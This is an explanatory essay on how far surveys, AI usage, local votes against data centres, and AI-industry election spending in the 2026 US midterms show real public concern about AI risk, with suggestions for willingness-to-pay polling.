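Some people use AI and also worry about it, though those who doubt that the public is worried often point to how many people use it. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of Americans had used AI in the previous month and 42% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, so at least 9% were in both groups. According to Ipsos, the share of Americans who use AI tools "often" rose from 17% in the autumn of 2025 to 24% by August 2026. Young adults are among the heaviest users, and they are also the group whose concern has risen most since 2023.

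Gallup found a similar pattern, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West", in its 37-country survey. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta rank near the top for worry, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones.

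Yet Gallup also found a strong relationship between frequent use and *less* worry. Both findings can be true, as two imaginary countries show:

| | Use AI daily | Worried among daily users | Worried among others | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Country B | 20% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

In each country, daily users are 20 points less likely to worry than everyone else. But country A has both more users and more worry, because something other than AI use makes all its people more anxious. That might be the news they read, or how much they trust their government. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that nobody knows whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether comfortable people are more willing to use it.

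Using AI every day is only weak evidence that someone is less worried about its risks, because one person's use hardly affects the overall danger.

Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that the danger would disappear if all of its billion users gave it up. If every user contributes equally, she would reduce the risk by one in two billion by quitting. If she values her own life at $10 million, quitting is worth half a cent to her. It would be worth a hundredth of a cent to someone who values their life equally but puts the risk at 1%. A chatbot that saves either of them an hour a week is worth far more, so both might use it equally often despite their different beliefs.

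The answer changes if she cares about strangers as much as about herself. One two-billionth of 8 billion deaths is four deaths, which would be a very good reason to quit. But few people treat their share of a collective danger this way. People who worry about the climate still drive to work, for example. Her continued use suggests only that she isn't a perfect altruist.

People's use of AI is better evidence of how much they worry about harms to themselves. Someone who says chatbots can't be trusted with private information, but gives one her medical records, either worries less than she claims or badly wants the advice. In an experiment at MIT by the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, many students gave up their friends' email addresses for a free pizza, whatever they had said about privacy.

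### Voting against data centres

People can oppose the AI industry more directly by opposing data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Opposition to them has grown quickly. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split, with 44% in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By the following summer, 61% of Americans in Annenberg's survey opposed new data centres in their area.

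On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four decisions that had opened land to a data centre, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

These votes avoid some of the usual problems with polls. They had legal or political consequences, and a habit of saying "yes" can't explain the results, because voters rejected the data centre in all 13 measures where "yes" meant allowing one. Wording may still have mattered. The restricting side averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't, though the measures also differed in other ways. Restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule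 requiring an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects.

The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Many measures reach the ballot because angry residents collect signatures, so towns that welcome data centres are less likely to vote on them. The results show strong opposition where people have organised, but polls are a better guide to the rest of the country.

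Opposing a data centre is also different from fearing AI. MPR News (2026) reported a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77% of Americans were concerned about data centres raising electricity costs. Residents also complain about noise, water use and falling property values, objections they might raise to any large industrial site. The best evidence that the two attitudes are separate is that opposition to data centres grew between Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, while fear of AI did not.

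A vote against a data centre doesn't by itself show concern about superintelligence. Some voters may be terrified of it, while others may use a chatbot all day and just not want the building near them.

### What part did AI play in the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that most voters told exit pollsters data centres were "a top issue". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported more cautiously that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. A voter can have several major factors, so this doesn't conflict with the 1% in Gallup's open question.

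The exit polls also show that a vote for Congress is a poor measure of a voter's opinion about AI. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still mostly voted Republican. Their votes don't show that their opposition was insincere, because they had to choose one candidate on the basis of taxes, immigration, the war and everything else.

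Donald Trump was a bigger influence on many of these votes. In July, 42% of registered voters thought of their vote as one against him and 22% as one for him, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026). In the same survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so many voters had no obvious way to express a view about AI. Lundry, who tracked the local measures, concluded that the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part voters could see.

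Campaign spending is no easier to interpret. AI and cryptocurrency companies funded super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $250 million in total. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

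But most of the money came from crypto. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), put crypto's spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for the AI groups. Three losing Republicans account for $58.6 million of the crypto money.

The AI groups did badly too. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general-election bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, an American campaign group that favours AI regulation (not the London polling firm of the same name), called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans in general had a bad year, and some of these candidates would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. A fairer test would compare them with Republicans in similar districts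 who received no AI money.

Campaigns' behaviour before the election may be better evidence of what voters cared about, because candidates and donors had good reasons to find out. The number of campaign ads mentioning data centres rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August, according to MPR News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the AI super PACs were changing tactics by late October in response to a backlash in both parties. Politicians evidently thought voters were angry about data centres, but that doesn't mean they thought voters were afraid of extinction.

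### How much would people pay?

The amount people would pay to reduce AI risk would be a better test of their concern than a rating, but very few studies have estimated it. None of the major 2026 polls described here asked how much tax people would pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely. The estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* comes from a model, not a survey.

The closest studies are about products. In a 2022 German experiment, Pascal König and colleagues found that consumers would pay more for an AI assistant that could explain itself, but not for one that was better for the environment. Because the buyer enjoys the benefit of explanations, this result is little evidence of what people would pay to protect everybody.

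The votes on data centres are one case in which people gave something up, because a town that refuses a data centre forgoes the taxes and jobs it would bring. But most voters may have thought they were giving up very little, since only 27% of Americans in a May Ipsos poll agreed that data centres would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their community.

Research on climate change suggests that fewer people would support a policy if they were told what it would cost them. In a 2016 poll by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago, most Americans wanted the government to address climate change, but 42% were unwilling to add even $1 a month to their electricity bill to pay for it.

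A pollster could ask the same kind of question about AI: "Would you vote for safety rules that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe in half, if they cost your household $200 a year?" Asking about a vote avoids the problem with personal use, because everyone would pay and the risk would fall. Showing each person a randomly chosen price would let researchers measure how fast support drops as the price rises.

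Surveys that ask what people would pay to reduce the risk from AI should also vary the size of the reduction. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people would pay the same to cut the risk from AI by one percentage point as by ten, their answers would show that they dislike the danger but not how large they think it is.
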